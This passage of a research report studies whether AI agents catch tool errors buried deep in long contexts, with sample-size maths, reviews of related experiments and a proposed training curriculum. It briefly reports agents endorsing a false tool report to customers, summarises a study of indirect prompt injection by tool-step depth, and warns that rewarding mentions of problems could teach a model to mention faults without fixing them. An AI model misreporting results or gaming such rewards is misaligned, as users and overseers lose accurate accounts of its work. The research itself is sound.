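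A test should also score the first reply and the end of the run separately. In the booking-fault runs where the agent relied on the false report, it still endorsed the report at the end in 14 of the 17 runs where it had seen the evidence beforehand. It had stopped endorsing the report in 26 of the 27 runs where it saw the evidence only afterwards, but by then it might already have told the customer that the flight was changed.

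### How many runs?

Suppose agents notice 90% of loud faults when they are recent and 80% when they are far back. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If all runs are independent, the number needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Here that is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per condition.

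This compares raw rates. Subtracting false alarms adds the uncertainty of two more rates, so the number rises.

| Difference to detect | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| Loud faults, 90% against 80%, raw rates | about 200 |
| Quiet faults, 59% against 49%, raw rates | about 390 |
| Loud faults, 90% against 80%, minus false alarms of 27% at both depths | about 500 |
| Loud faults, 90% against 80%, minus false alarms of 5% at both depths | about 270 |

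A stricter definition of noticing, which requires the agent to identify the particular fault, can be worthwhile because fewer remarks about correct results will count as false alarms.

Runs on the same task also tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than independent runs. Kraishan's 374 quiet-fault trials covered 24 tasks. Their confidence interval was 25.5 points wide, whereas the same number of independent trials would have given one about 10 points wide. By that measure, the 374 trials provided as much information as about 57 independent ones.

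Using each saved run in every layout would help, because a hard task would then lower the noticing rate in all the layouts, and its difficulty would mostly cancel out of the comparison. But the effect of position may vary between tasks, and repeating one task many times can't average out that variation, so 200 different saved runs are better than 20 runs repeated ten times each.

With 500 runs in each of the 30 conditions, the full test would take 15,000 runs and about 1.7 billion input tokens for the first replies alone. A sensible first stage would use only tool results and the three 160,000-token layouts. Testing each layout with loud faults, quiet faults and correct results would give nine conditions and 4,500 runs.

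### The closest existing experiments

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, came closest to the saved-run design. They took 53 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop and replaced the result of one order lookup, leaving the earlier history unchanged. The replacement was an error message, a wrong order status or a payment method that didn't belong to the customer. They then read the probability of each possible next action from one model, Qwen3-8B, so they needed no judge.

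The error message made the model more likely to look up an order or customer record again in 34 of the 53 tasks and less likely in 2. The researchers repeated the measurement after later calls, with the error still in the context. The table gives the number of tasks in which the probability of another lookup rose minus the number in which it fell.

| Calls after the faulty one | Tasks measured | Net increase after an error message | Net increase after a wrong status |
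|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 (46 for wrong status) | +32 | +3 |
| 1 | 51 (45) | +13 | −2 |
| 2 | 41 (39) | +12 | +1 |
| 3 | 19 (19) | +2 | −1 |

The agent's response to the error weakened over later calls. Distance from the error could explain this, but later calls also belong to different steps of the task, and fewer tasks lasted that long. The wrong status did not consistently prompt checking at any point. In the 15 cases where it changed the model's most likely action, the new action was never a check, and in 9 of them it changed the shop's records.

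The history also followed a script. By the second call after the fault, the scripted action was no longer the model's first choice in a third to a half of cases, even when the results were correct. A position test should save the tested model's own runs, so that the record contains only choices the model made.

Other experiments moved something different or changed several things at once. Gumaan moved a failed call back by only about 100 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding after a task description hurt two models more than padding before it, but they moved the task, not an error, and refusals made the scores harder to interpret. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) found that inserted text influenced one model in 60% of runs at the first tool step and in none at the fourth and fifth, largely because runs ended before reaching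 the text. The experiment therefore varied the tool step as well as the token position. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) covers decisive errors in the first, middle or last third of a run, but tests whether an auditor can find them afterwards.

*AndroidFlux* (2026) compares two ways to help phone-operating agents after a mistake in 312 recorded episodes. Letting the agent retry from just before the mistake improved results by 8.8 points for early mistakes and 3.4 for late ones. Giving the agent one correct recovery action hardly helped after early mistakes but added 5.9 points after late ones. The paper attributes this to the long history behind a late mistake. That may be right, but late mistakes also occur at a different stage of the task than early ones. Adding padding to the episodes with early mistakes would show whether a long history alone makes the recovery action more useful.

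### Training on tool failures

If position does matter, training might reduce its effect. Agents can learn to handle tool failures better. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on more than 50,000 examples of tool use, about 80% of which contained failures. They cut each failed run at its first error and had GPT-5 write the recovery, such as a retry, a switch to another tool or a report that the task couldn't be done. When the trained agent is running, the system also matches each new error to a bank of more than 55 examples and supplies the recommended response.

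The table shows the share of failures from which the models recovered.

| Model | Untrained | Trained, without the example bank | Trained, with the example bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training alone accounts for 27 to 38 points of the gain, and the example bank adds another 15 to 31. These gains are large, but GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results. The paper also claims that the skill carries over to unfamiliar errors, but the recovery rates it gives for them are the same as those in its main table, so the claim is hard to assess.

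The written recoveries seem to matter, because models trained on failures without them learned to retry once and often missed the need to change plan or switch tools.

However, PALADIN doesn't teach a model to act on an old error. The harness injected each failure at a chosen turn and the recovery began right after it, so the error was at the end of the context when the model had to respond. The training examples were also limited to 8,192 tokens. A model could become excellent at handling recent errors and still be as likely as before to miss one from 100,000 tokens earlier.

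Other training methods vary how hard the failures are. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The tool and user problems in this training become harder as the model handles them better. This improved results in unreliable environments without worsening results in normal ones. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also adjusts the difficulty during training, and *Bench2Robust* (2026) introduces harder scenarios in five phases.

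Too many failures can hinder learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated a low rate of tool errors during training but did worse on every measure when 10% of calls failed. At that rate, a run of ten calls has a 65% chance of at least one error, and the model completes too few tasks to learn from its successes.

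### Training on facts at every position

Long-context training already varies position for ordinary facts. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* describes 1.4 million long examples, each with one or more 128-token passages placed at random among unrelated text. The researchers spread the total lengths evenly between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens to keep the model from favouring a particular length. Across three retrieval tests, the average gap in performance between positions fell from 56.2 points to 13.9, while scores on short tasks hardly changed.

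*Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) reports about 99% accuracy after similar training, with the right passage placed 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. Both results come from old models answering direct questions, so they don't show whether similar training would teach an agent when to look for errors.

### A curriculum that samples context depth

A curriculum for agents could combine the two methods. For each saved failure, the data-preparation program would choose a total length L and a fractional depth d independently of the task step. If p tokens precede the failure in the record, the program would add dL − p tokens of padding before it and (1 − d)L after it. For example, to place a failure at step 10, preceded by 10,000 tokens, halfway through a 160,000-token context, the program would add 70,000 tokens of padding before it and 80,000 after.

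Some combinations of step and depth are impossible because the program can't remove the record that led to the failure. A failure at step 40, with 40,000 tokens before it, can have a depth of 10% only in a context of at least 400,000 tokens. If the program discarded such cases, late failures would again tend to have high depths, which is the link the curriculum was meant to break. With contexts of 160,000 tokens, the program could avoid this by using only failures from the first 16 steps and depths of 10% or more.

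Training could begin with short contexts and recent errors, then move the errors further back as the model improves. The reward should depend on the final state of the task and the accuracy of the agent's report. If the reward depended on mentioning a problem, the model could learn to mention problems without fixing them.

The most obvious risk is that the model learns to distrust every old result. If most long training records contain an unresolved fault, training usually rewards suspicion, but in real use most results are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 old results are wrong, and an agent catches 90% of those but also questions 27% of the correct ones. It would find 18 real faults and raise about 265 false alarms. Many would lead only to an extra lookup, but repeating a payment to check it could do real damage.

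The training data should therefore include correct results with the same padding and at the same depths as the errors, along with errors that the agent has already resolved. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) creates resolved errors by inserting a wrong call, its error message and a correction before a randomly chosen step, while keeping the right next action the same. This could teach the model to leave resolved errors alone, although the method varies the step rather than the number of tokens.

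A model could also learn to recognise the padding instead of the fault. If faults always came where one block of text ended and another began, the model could detect them from the join alone. Examples without faults therefore need the same joins, and the final test should use tools and padding that the model has never seen.

None of these training studies sampled an error's context depth independently of its task step, and no published curriculum for agents appears to have done so. A fair trial would train two copies of a model on the same failures with the same amount of padding, one with the errors always at the end and the other with the errors spread across all depths. Without the first copy as a control, any improvement in the second might be due only to practice with long contexts. The retrieval results suggest that the second copy would do better on loud faults far back in the context.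 The outcome for quiet faults is much less certain, because agents miss many of them even when they are recent.
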